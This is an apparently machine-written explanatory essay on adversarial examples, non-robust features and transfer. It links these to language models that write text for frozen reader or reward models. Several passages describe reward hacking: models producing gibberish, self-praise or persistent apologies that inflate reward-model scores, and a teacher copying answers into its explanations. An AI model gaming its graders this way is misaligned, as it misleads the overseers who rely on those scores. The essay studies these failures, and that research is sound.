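# Adversarial examples, transfer between models, and the exploitation of reader models

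## What it means for a text to exploit its reader

Language models now write a good deal of text that mainly other language models will read. One model summarizes a long record, drafts instructions or explains the solution to a problem, and a second model uses the result to do a task. An obvious way to grade the first model is by how well the second one does, but the grade alone doesn't show why it rose. The text may give the second model information about the task, or it may contain a pattern that happens to push this particular model towards outputs that score well, regardless of what the pattern means or whether it means anything.

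Image recognition researchers have known for more than a decade that a change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misidentify the object in a photograph. They call such an altered input an adversarial example, and they have long disagreed about whether the network is responding to a real pattern in the data or simply making an error. Much of what they have learned is relevant to texts that one model writes for another.

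### Writer, artifact and reader

*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) gives a simple example of this arrangement from education. A language model reads part of a pupil's record of answers to exercise questions and writes a short summary of what the pupil has mastered and where the pupil goes wrong. Another model receives only the summary and a question, and predicts whether the pupil will answer correctly. The summarising model's reward is the accuracy of these predictions, minus a penalty for length. During training, it writes several summaries of the same record, and reinforcement learning makes those that score above the group's average more probable. The predicting model stays fixed throughout.

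The writer is the model or search procedure that produces the artifact, which can be a text, a prompt, an explanation, a patch on an image or a whole training set. The reader is the model or person that uses the artifact to do the task.

Recent work uses the same design with other measures of success. *SUMONE* (2026) rewards a summariser for the memory of AI agents when a frozen model can rebuild hidden passages of the history from the summary, as judged by another model. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) gives a high reward when a solver continues from the summary much as it would have from the full reasoning.

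A high score means little if the reader would have scored as well with no artifact at all. Ge, Li and Huang (2025), in *WST*, build that comparison into the reward. Their writer is a small model that drafts instructions for a larger one. For each problem the larger model produces $K$ answers with the instructions in view, and the writer receives

$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g(m_k) - s,$$

where $g(m_k)$ is the score of the $k$-th answer and $s$ is the larger model's average score over ten attempts on its own. The quantity $r$ is the gain: the reader's score with the artifact minus its score without it. It can be negative. Ge and colleagues found that instructions from a capable model with no training for the job sometimes left the reader slightly worse off.

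### When the score rises and the text gets worse

Some of the clearest failures occur in a simpler version of this setup, where the fixed model only grades the text. The grader is usually a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score the quality of an answer.

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same base language model for creative writing separately against two graders. One was a scalar reward model, which reads a text and returns a single number. The other compares two texts, writes a critique and then scores both, and the model trained against it is called Writing-Zero. The responses of the model trained against the scalar grader drifted into gibberish early on and became largely unreadable. Jia and colleagues tested the models on WritingBench, a public benchmark, and on 211 requests of their own. They graded the responses to their own requests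 with a separate reward model whose scores tracked human judgement well.

| Model | WritingBench | In-house test set |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Trained on the scalar reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Writing-Zero | 8.29 | 3.84 |

The model's score of 8.87 was the highest on WritingBench in the comparison, above DeepSeek-R1's, but Jia and colleagues struck it through as probably inflated. The model had not been trained to score well on WritingBench, so what it had learned to do to one grader seems to have worked on another. The in-house grader was harder to exploit, but it still scored the gibberish-prone model well above the untrained one.

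The scalar reward model was the better judge of ordinary writing, so the problem was not simply a poor reward model. On the team's set of cultural and creative texts, it picked the version people preferred 64.7% of the time, against 57.5% for the comparing grader. Accuracy on normal texts is evidently a poor guide to how a grader will perform once a writer optimises against it. A grader can also give high scores to some strange texts without favouring strange text in general. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that a top-ranked reward model scored optimised gibberish above reference answers from GPT-5 but gave random strings low scores.

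Text that exploits a reward model can also be readable, which makes the exploit harder to notice than gibberish. The model that Jia and colleagues trained on the scalar reward also padded its answers with praise and justification of its own work, about seven times as much as Writing-Zero did. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies. The model trained on its scores learned to apologise persistently, and the training run collapsed. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), models trained on a grader's scores for their reasoning steps reached near-perfect scores while their true accuracy stayed the same.

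The full arrangement, in which the reader has a task, can fail in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) gave a teacher model both a problem and its solution and asked for an explanation. They rewarded the teacher according to how probable a student model found the solution after reading the explanation, with a penalty for steps the student would have found improbable from the question alone. Without the penalty, the teacher copied the solution into the explanation, which made the solution probable to the student because pretrained language models tend to repeat text they have just read. Students trained on those explanations averaged 34.1 on three mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 39.2 for the same model without such training and 49.5 for students of the teacher trained with the full reward.

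This case is hard to classify because whether a text carries information about "the task" depends on which task is meant. The copied solution is legible and gives the full answer to one problem, but it doesn't help with the next. The reward measured how well that solution could be recovered, while the researchers cared about learning to solve such problems.

### Where a gain comes from

Task-relevant information is anything in an artifact that narrows down the right answer to a stated task, or the way to reach it. For example, the sentence "This pupil forgets to carry when adding" contains task-relevant information that any competent reader who understands it can use. GPT-4o predicted a simulated pupil's answers with 98% accuracy when Berthon and van der Schaar gave it a true description of the pupil's knowledge.

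Reader exploitation is a gain that comes from triggering properties of the reader rather than from conveying information. A reader idiosyncrasy is a narrower concept. It is a response that only one reader, or one family of readers, has to some input pattern.

Exploitation and idiosyncrasy are different properties, and a text can have either without the other. Pretrained language models in general tend to repeat nearby text, so a writer can exploit this habit without relying on anything idiosyncratic. A summary in Hungarian may help only one of two readers and still be full of information. The usual check is to try the text on a held-out reader, meaning one that played no part in the writer's optimisation. This can reveal that a text is idiosyncratic, but it will miss a weakness that both readers share.

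Most real artifacts probably benefit from both information and exploitation, and some gains have simpler explanations. The trained summaries in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* might have helped only because fewer of them hit a length cap. To test this, the researchers trained another summariser on a length penalty alone. It almost never hit the cap, yet the solver's accuracy on competition mathematics was 11.2 points lower. Staying under the cap was therefore not enough to produce the gain, but this control leaves open whether the rest came from information or exploitation.

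### Adversarial examples

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the definitions that much later work uses. Take an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and a network with fixed weights $\theta$. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network does on that image, so a high loss means that it gives the correct label little probability. An attacker may add a change $\delta$ to the image, but only one from an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. The usual choice for $\mathcal{S}$ is a distance limit under which no pixel moves by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The attacker then looks for

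$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

If the network misclassifies the result, $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example.

The standard way to search for one is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

From the inside out: the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and throws away the size. Every pixel then moves one step of length $\alpha$ that way. Finally the projection $\Pi$ returns any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to the edge of the permitted range. (The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because the procedure descends on the negative of the loss.)

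Mądry and colleagues restarted this search 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. For a given image, the final losses clustered tightly, but the solutions were far apart and the changes pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. So a single network has many unrelated weak spots of about equal strength around one image, and the starting point determines which one a search finds.

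The attack above is untargeted, since any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a label $t$ beforehand and searches for the nearby image that the network most readily assigns to it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, write this as

$$x_{adv} = \underset{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L_C(x', t),$$

with $L_C$ the loss of the attacked classifier $C$. To a person the result still looks like the original object.

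Many such inputs also fool networks the attacker had no access to. The transfer rate is the share of inputs optimised on one model that have the same effect on another. If 100 altered images fool one network and 40 of them also fool a second, the rate is 40%. A targeted attack transfers only if the second network makes the error the attacker chose, while any error counts for an untargeted attack. Transferred attacks are generally weaker than direct ones. Mądry and colleagues hardened a network by training it on PGD examples. It kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, under their strongest direct attack, and more than 64% when the altered images were made using other networks.

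### How far the comparison goes

Attacking an image classifier and training a writer against a frozen reader model have the same structure. Both involve a model with fixed weights, a number that depends on the model's output, and a search that changes the input until the number improves. Neither search depends on why the number improved. Gradient steps easily find inputs that change a classifier's output for reasons no person can see, so there is no good reason to assume that reinforcement learning against a frozen reader never finds such inputs.

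But an attack lowers accuracy, while the writer is rewarded for raising it, which is harder. Pushing the reader toward almost any other answer is enough to spoil a correct one. To improve answers over many questions, the text has to push the reader toward the correct answer each time. A fixed trigger cannot do that, except by correcting a consistent fault in the reader. A large gain on new questions is therefore some evidence that the text conveyed information.

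The strength of that evidence depends on what the writer knew. Berthon and van der Schaar's summariser can work from the pupil's record and has to anticipate answers it has not seen. Cetin and colleagues' teacher had the solution and could pass it on by any means that influenced the student. The same mathematics covers both attacking and helping a reader, because setting $t$ to the correct label in the formula for a targeted attack makes the search produce a helpful input.

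The distance limit is the other large difference. In the image case, it largely separates information from trigger, because a person sees the same cat before and after, so the visible cat can't be what changed the network's answer. A text usually has no original that it must resemble. The writer can change the meaning as freely as the wording, and a single summary can hold sound information in one sentence and a trigger in the next. Designers do add restraints, such as the length penalty in *SUMONE* or Cetin and colleagues' penalty on improbable steps, but a length penalty keeps a summary short without making its words mean anything. Adversarial suffixes, token strings that a search procedure finds and appends to a prompt, are an intermediate case, because the original request stays intact while the addition can be anything.

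Ilyas and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a gain must come either from information about the task or from some property of the reader. They attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns in ordinary data that are "highly predictive, yet brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans".

Something similar could happen in a text. Suppose the writer in the school example ends its summaries of weak pupils with one meaningless string and its summaries of strong pupils with another, and the frozen reader happens to lean towards "wrong" after the first and "right" after the second. The strings predict the pupils' answers, so they carry statistical information about the task. But no teacher could understand them, changing one character might reverse their effect, and a different reader might get nothing from them. It is unclear whether such strings should count as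 information, exploitation, or a third category that needs its own test.

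## Features that predict the label but are easily flipped

Image collections seem to contain something like the meaningless strings in the school example. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a network that labels a slightly altered picture of a dog as a cat is responding to a pattern that does tend to accompany cats in unaltered photographs.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had already proved that, in one simple artificial setting, a classifier has to give up some accuracy to withstand attack. They attributed this to robust and standard classifiers learning different features. Ilyas and colleagues built on this idea by defining the two kinds of feature and looking for both in real images.

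### Useful features and robust features

Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature, in the very broad sense that Ilyas and colleagues use, is any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. They scale each feature to have mean zero and variance one, so that units don't matter. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho.$$

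Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data, and $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive when the sign of the feature matches the label, so the condition is met when the feature correlates with the correct answer. Furriness is useful for telling cats from trucks, and a texture that nobody could name or point to is just as useful if it correlates equally well.

A robust feature has to pass a harder test. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if

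$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker can make, and "inf" picks the most damaging one for each image. A useful, non-robust feature correlates clearly with the label on ordinary data, but the worst allowed changes push its average correlation below zero. The attacker can therefore make the feature point to the wrong class, not just erase it.

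The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), following Tsipras and colleagues, describe a toy data set with one robust feature and many weak ones. Each input contains a number $x_0$ that equals the label $y$ ($+1$ or $-1$) 90% of the time and $-y$ otherwise, plus $d$ further numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $10y/\sqrt{d}$ and variance 1. If $d = 10{,}000$, each weak number averages $+0.1$ in one class and $-0.1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches the label only about 54% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000, divided by 100, averages $+10$ or $-10$ with the same standard deviation, so its sign almost always matches the label.

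An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.2, a fifth of the random variation, can at worst shrink $x_0$ from 1 to 0.8, which keeps its sign. But the same size of change can move the average of each weak number from $+0.1$ to $-0.1$, which moves the scaled sum from $+10$ to $-10$.

| Feature | Average of $y \cdot f(x)$, ordinary inputs | The same, after the worst change | Correct labels, ordinary inputs | Correct labels, after the worst change |
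|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ | 0.80 | 0.60 | 90% | 90% |
| Sum of the weak numbers, scaled to variance one | 1.00 | −1.00 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely more on the sum, because its training doesn't reward robustness. Adversarial training, which replaces each training image with its worst allowed alteration, makes the classifier rely more on $x_0$. In the toy example, this lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by about ten percentage points.

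The online journal *Distill* published several comments on the work in August 2019, along with the team's replies. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, asked what such features would look like in the simplest case, a weighted sum of pixels $a^\top x$. For these the robust test reduces to a subtraction:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

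The denominator $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the data, and $\|a\|_*$ is the most that an input change of size one can move that sum. In the toy example, the formula subtracts 0.2 from the usefulness of $x_0$ and 1.99 from the usefulness of the scaled sum.

Goh applied the formula to CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. His features were the main directions along which the images vary. The directions that captured fine detail were less robust than the others but also less useful. Features that were both useful and fragile were "conspicuously absent", so he had to build them. One way was to add up many fragile, nearly useless features, as in the toy example.

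His other construction exposes a flaw in the definition. It mixes $x_0$ in equal parts with a useless number that the attacker can shift by 5. The mixture has a usefulness of 0.57, but the attacker's worst change lowers that to about −3.1, so it counts as a useful, non-robust feature even though all its predictive power comes from $x_0$. In the school example, this would correspond to a clear sentence about the pupil, read by a model that also reacts to stray punctuation. The definition puts this case in the same category as a summary whose only helpful part is a meaningless string. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted the point about the definition but replied that their experiments rule out such mixtures as the explanation for their results.

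### Removing the brittle features from a training set

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to strip non-robust features out of CIFAR-10 itself. They took an adversarially trained network and treated the activations in its second-to-last layer, $g(x)$, as the list of features it uses. For each training image $x$ they picked another training image at random and altered it by gradient descent until its activations were close to those of $x$:

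$$\min_{x_r}\; \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2.$$

The team then gave the altered image $x_r$ the label of $x$. The starting image was unrelated to that label, so features the robust network ignores should no longer predict it. They called this training set "robustified" and trained a new network on it in the ordinary way. As a control, they built a second set from the activations of a normally trained network.

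| Training | Ordinary test images | Under attack, size 0.25 | Under attack, size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Normal, on robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Normal, on control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The attack sizes are straight-line distances, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel value by about two of its 255 steps.

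Ordinary training on the robustified set produced a fairly robust network, with no change to the network or the training method. This is good evidence that the data contribute to the vulnerability. It also counts against any claim that a standard part of training, such as the optimiser or the network design, makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data.

Part of the gap between 48.2% and 82.5% comes from the difference between robustified and real pictures, since Ilyas and colleagues found that the same network kept 62.5% accuracy under attack on robustified test images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with a limit on the change to each pixel and found a much larger gap. At a limit of 8/255, the network trained on robustified images kept 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

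To find out why, they ran the robustifying procedure again, using the activations of the network trained on robustified images. If that network had relied on robust features, the new images should have looked like the ones whose activations they copied. Instead, they mostly looked like their starting images, as images built from an ordinary network do. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the non-robust features had come back. They attribute this to robust features being partly made up of useful non-robust ones, which ordinary training can pick up while ignoring the rest. If texts behave similarly, filtering an artifact through a robust reader wouldn't stop a less robust reader from responding to brittle patterns that survived the filter.

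### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which they tried to leave only non-robust features for a network to learn from. For each training image, they chose a target class $t$, ran a targeted attack on a normally trained network, and stored the altered image with $t$ as its label. A picture of a frog, changed too little for a person to notice, might go into the new training set as a "horse".

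They made two versions, one with random targets and one where the target was always the next class in the list, so that every frog became a "horse" and every horse a "ship". They trained networks from scratch on these pictures alone and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels. Besides CIFAR-10, they used restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs sorted into nine broad animal groups.

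| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed-rule target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiments, they got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule, so the effect is real, though the fixed-rule figure varies a good deal. The effect also doesn't depend on peculiarities of the original test images. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, the original team's networks scored 55% with random labels and 44% with the fixed rule.

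Engstrom and colleagues contrast two possible worlds to explain why the second network reached an accuracy of 63.3%. In the only one that fits this result, the attacker has altered patterns that real horses tend to show. A network that learns to associate these patterns with the label "horse" will then recognise some real horses, even if every "horse" in its training set was visibly something else. In the other world, the first network is accurate but gives heavy weight to some pattern that has no connection with horses in real photographs. An attacker can exploit this flaw, and a second network trained on the attacked pictures would learn it too. That network would do no better than guessing on ordinary test photographs, because the pattern does not help to classify them.

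The fixed-rule set is the more demanding test because each visible shape is now consistently paired with the same wrong label. A network could learn from the shapes that frogs are "horses" and horses are "ships", or it could learn that the faint horse pattern means "horse". When shown an ordinary horse, a network that learned from shapes should answer "ship", and one that learned from the faint patterns should answer "horse". Ilyas and colleagues found that, over the whole test set, the network gave the true class 43.7% of the time and the shifted class 16.2% of the time.

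They also built a fixed-rule training set by attacking an adversarially trained network, which should make little use of non-robust features. A network trained on this set reversed the earlier result, giving the shifted class for 65.5% of test images and the true class for 5.8%. So networks do learn from visible shapes when the perturbations contain no features that predict the label better.

### Leakage of robust features

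*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured a weakness in the random-label result. A small perturbation can shift a robust feature slightly, though not enough to reverse it. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with an attacker who can move it by 0.1. Before the attack, the feature's average agreement with the random labels is zero. The attack raises the feature by 0.1 in every picture newly labeled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every picture newly labeled "dog". The average agreement is then 0.1, which is small but consistent and in the same direction as in the original data. A network could learn an ordinary, visible cue from it.

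Goh took the ten features of a robust linear classifier, whose robustness he could verify exactly, and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone, using the random-label set. It reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. He compared this with 88%, but that is the restricted ImageNet result, and the network's matching CIFAR-10 accuracy is 63.3%. Since guessing gives 10%, leaked robust features account for at least a quarter of the network's accuracy above chance. The true share could be larger, because Goh tested only linear features.

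On the fixed-rule set, the same procedure gave 6.81%, which is below chance. Leakage can't help there because the robust feature still contradicts the label after the attack. A dog labeled "cat", for example, starts at −1 and moves only to −0.9. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly drive most of the fixed-rule accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-rule set with this problem in mind. The 43.7% is therefore the figure to rely on, although the 63.3% is higher.

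The fixed-rule set also answers the objection about mixed features. If the network had relied on mixtures of a robust signal and a useless fragile one, the attack would have flipped only the useless part. The robust part would have stayed linked to the wrong label, and the new network would have failed on ordinary images. Goh had noticed this himself and was surprised that the experiment separates two cases that the definition treats as one. He wrote that finding a definition that separates them was still an open problem.

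Engstrom and colleagues say they never claimed that every adversarial example works through useful features. They accept Preetum Nakkiran's examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. They also accept that some features may be learnable only by certain kinds of network.

### How a perturbation can carry information about a class

It may still seem odd that something that looks like noise could contain enough "horse" to teach a network about horses. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked through a case simple enough for proofs. They consider a network with one hidden layer and two classes, trained on images $x_n$ that are nearly perpendicular to one another, as high-dimensional data often are. After long training, such a network classifies a new image $z$ by the sign of

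$$B(z) = \sum_{n} \lambda_n\, y_n\, \langle x_n, z\rangle,$$

where the weights $\lambda_n$ are positive and $\langle x_n, z\rangle$ measures the similarity between $z$ and the training image $x_n$. In effect, the network adds up similarities to one class and subtracts similarities to the other.

The most efficient attack on this rule follows directly. To push an image towards the label $t$, the attacker adds

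$$\eta = \varepsilon\, t\, \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\left\|\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k\right\|}.$$

This is a faint overlay of all the training images from the target class, minus all those from the other class. A person sees thousands of superimposed pictures as noise, but the overlay still contains the information that separates the classes.

Suppose now that a new network learns only from attacked pictures with target labels $t_n$. Kumano and colleagues prove that it decides by the sign of

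$$\underbrace{\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \lambda'_n}}_{\text{pictures with wrong labels}} \;+\; \underbrace{\varepsilon\,\frac{B(z)}{\left\|\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\right\|}}_{\text{perturbations}}.$$

The perturbation term is the original rule $B(z)$ multiplied by a positive number, so on its own it would reproduce the first network's decisions exactly. The picture term interferes with it, but when the target labels are random, similar images carry conflicting labels and their contributions largely cancel out. For a test image that weakly resembles many training images, the perturbation term grows relative to the picture term with the square root of the number of training images, so with enough of them it determines the decision. The argument can fail for a test image that closely resembles a few training images, since the wrong labels on those images may determine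 the decision instead.

The same theory covers networks trained on random noise plus perturbations instead of photographs. Such a network can still classify natural images, although it has never seen one. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* relies on strong simplifications. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* removes some of them by proving a similar result for wide two-layer networks and any data distribution. Kumano and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the class information in the perturbation is robust or non-robust. Their proof helps explain the relabelling results but does not confirm everything that Ilyas and colleagues infer from them.

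A less striking explanation is that the second network simply copies the first. Eric Wallace raised this possibility in the *Distill* exchange and showed that networks can also learn from other sets of wrongly labelled images, with no attack involved. Engstrom and colleagues largely agreed, but pointed out that the second network can't be copying the first one's weights, because the experiment also works across different architectures. It copies features instead, which helps only if those features were already predictive. For example, if a mediocre network labels any picture with a green background "frog", a new network trained on those labels will associate green with frogs and do better than chance, because real frogs often sit on something green.

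*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) explains the experiment by geometry alone. If the first network draws its boundary just below all the pictures of cats and just above all the pictures of guacamole, a small step moves a cat below the boundary, where it is labelled "guacamole", and a guacamole above it, where it is labelled "cat". A network trained on the displaced pictures with these labels learns that cats belong above the boundary, which is where the original cats are. This account needs no separate family of non-robust features, although the paper presents it as an alternative that doesn't necessarily contradict the explanation based on them. The relabelling experiments establish that perturbations carry class information that works on new images, but they don't settle whether that information comes as distinct "features" in any ordinary sense.

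### When the attacker's distance differs from the data's

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a case in which they can calculate vulnerability exactly. Each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y \cdot \mu_*, \Sigma_*).$$

The clouds are centred at $\mu_*$ and $-\mu_*$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$ describes how widely the points spread in each direction. A learner that fits this model by maximum likelihood classifies a point $x$ by the sign of $x^\top \Sigma_*^{-1} \mu_*$. The factor $\Sigma_*^{-1}$ makes the learner measure distance relative to the spread of the data.

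Suppose one coordinate has class averages of $\pm 5$ and a standard deviation of 1, and another has averages of $\pm 0.1$ and a standard deviation of 0.02. Both separate the classes equally well, because each average lies five standard deviations from zero. However, the attacker's changes are measured in absolute distance, not in standard deviations. A change of 0.2 hardly matters along the wide coordinate, but along the narrow one it moves a point from the middle of one class to the middle of the other, which makes the narrow coordinate a useful, non-robust feature.

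One of their theorems makes the mismatch precise. The attacker pays a penalty for larger changes, set by a constant $C$, and the attack raises the learner's loss by

$$\mathrm{tr}\left[\left(I + (C\,\Sigma_* - I)^{-1}\right)^2\right] - d,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Suppose there are two independent coordinates and $C = 4$. If both have variance 1, the formula gives about 1.6. If the variances are 1.7 and 0.3, with the same total, it gives about 35. For a given total variance, the damage is smallest when the data spread equally in every direction, which is when the learner's sense of distance matches the attacker's.

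Adversarial training brings the two measures closer together. It leaves the class centres where they are but replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2},$$

where $\lambda$ tends to fall as the attacker's budget grows. With $\lambda = 2$, variances of 1.7 and 0.3 become about 2.6 and 1.07. The classifier now treats the narrow coordinate as much noisier than it is and gives it less weight, at some cost in accuracy. A further theorem shows that the gradients of such a classifier can line up better with the direction from one class to the other. This may be why the gradients of robust image networks look more meaningful to people.

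Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because people choose the distance under which a change counts as small, and nothing in the training data makes a network conform to that choice. They infer that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its decisions can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to a person. By the same reasoning, a truthful account of why a text helped a reader model might make no sense to people.

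A robust classifier doesn't always have to be less accurate. The same paper describes a distribution for which some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but normal training finds one that is accurate and brittle. Results on Gaussian data also don't always carry over to images. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) proves that a classifier for two Gaussian classes can reach perfect test accuracy even when an arbitrarily strong adversary has altered its training data, which does not happen on CIFAR-10. The two-Gaussian model shows how a mismatch of distances could produce vulnerability, but the evidence that it does so in photographs has to come from the experiments.

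### Superficial cues and changing conditions

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks thought the hypothesis was sound but narrower than necessary. In a comment to which Engstrom and colleagues replied, they called it a special case of a familiar principle: models fail when conditions change because they rely on superficial correlations in their training data. On this view, an adversarial attack is the worst possible change. They cited networks that identified 50% of images correctly on ImageNet's 1,000-class task from only the finest detail in each photograph, which looks plain grey to a person and was not added by an attacker. They also objected that adversarially trained networks are "robust" only in a limited sense, since adversarial training cut accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%.

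Engstrom and colleagues agreed that small pixel changes are a tiny part of what models should withstand. They added that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a defect that would disappear as models improved, whereas useful but brittle features would remain. The two positions are similar, since the formal definition allows any set of changes $\Delta(x)$, including fog as well as pixel noise. A feature is therefore robust only relative to a particular set of changes, and anyone applying the idea to text has to specify which changes of wording that set includes.

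In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five collections of small medical images, with random target labels. Networks trained only on the altered images scored 59.24% on PathMNIST (tissue images), where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), where guessing gives 50%. The altered training images would have looked unchanged and wrongly labelled to a radiologist.

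The researchers also compared normal with adversarial training, on ordinary test images and on versions corrupted by blur, noise, compression and similar effects. These are the results for the tissue images and for OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans:

| Training | Tissue, ordinary | Tissue, corrupted | Retina, ordinary | Retina, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.55% | 24.89% | 82.90% | 27.72% |
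| Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 72.60% | 60.90% |

The cues that helped on clean images seem to have done harm when image quality changed, much as Gilmer and Hendrycks would expect. But here adversarial training protected against everyday corruptions on every dataset except the chest X-rays, which is better than the fog result would suggest.

The scores of 59.24% and 81.62% probably overstate the usefulness of non-robust features somewhat. Mouton and colleagues used only random target labels, so some robust features may have leaked in, as Goh found on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training also makes learning harder in other ways, so the twelve-point loss on clean tissue images doesn't measure only the contribution of non-robust features. The researchers note that they tested one type of network on low-resolution images and used only artificial corruptions.

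A useful feature predicts the label on average, so it can still mislead on particular images, even with no attack and no change in conditions. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among the 50,000 unmodified photographs in ImageNet's validation set. With one common architecture, only the adversarially trained network was right on 2,140 photographs (4.3%), and only the normally trained network was right on 5,002. Across other pairs of networks, only the robust one was right on roughly 3% to 5% of the photographs.

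Removing fine detail from those 2,140 photographs restored the correct answer in 31.8% of cases. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that brittle cues had overridden the visible content. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the photographs were selected so that the normal network was wrong on all of them, and any change could only raise its score. Two differently trained networks will also always disagree about some images. The instability of the set is more telling. Trimming 2% from the edges removed 738 photographs from the set and added 873 new ones. The sets for two different architectures typically shared less than 15% of the photographs in either set. Whether a brittle cue misleads a network evidently depends as much on the network as on the photograph.

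## Adversarial examples without usable features, and features only some learners can use

If a brittle cue can depend so heavily on the network, some adversarial examples might depend on the network alone and reflect no real pattern in the data. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) deliberately built such examples. He accepted the relabelling experiments, in which networks learned to recognise real horses from altered pictures of frogs labelled as horses. But he argued that those experiments show what the standard search for adversarial examples happens to find, and that a different search finds plain errors almost as reliably.

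### An attack that fools one network and spares the others

Suppose PGD turns a picture of a dog into a "plane". Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so steps towards "plane" may well make the picture slightly bluer. Blue is a genuine clue to planes, and a second network could learn it from the altered picture. To keep such clues out, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design as the one he was attacking, each from a different random start, and minimised

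$$L(f, x, y_{targ}) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right].$$

Here $f$ is the attacked network, the $f_i$ are the ten others, $y$ is the true label and $y_{targ}$ is the wrong label the attacker wants. The first term is the ordinary targeted attack loss. The second is the average loss of the other ten networks on the true label, which stays low only while they still classify the image as a dog. If making the picture bluer moves all eleven networks towards "plane", the first term falls but the second rises, so the search favours changes that only $f$ responds to.

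He then tested the altered CIFAR-10 images on a newly trained network that had not been used in the search. The changes to each image were limited to 8/255 per pixel ($L_\infty$) or a Euclidean distance of 2.5 ($L_2$).

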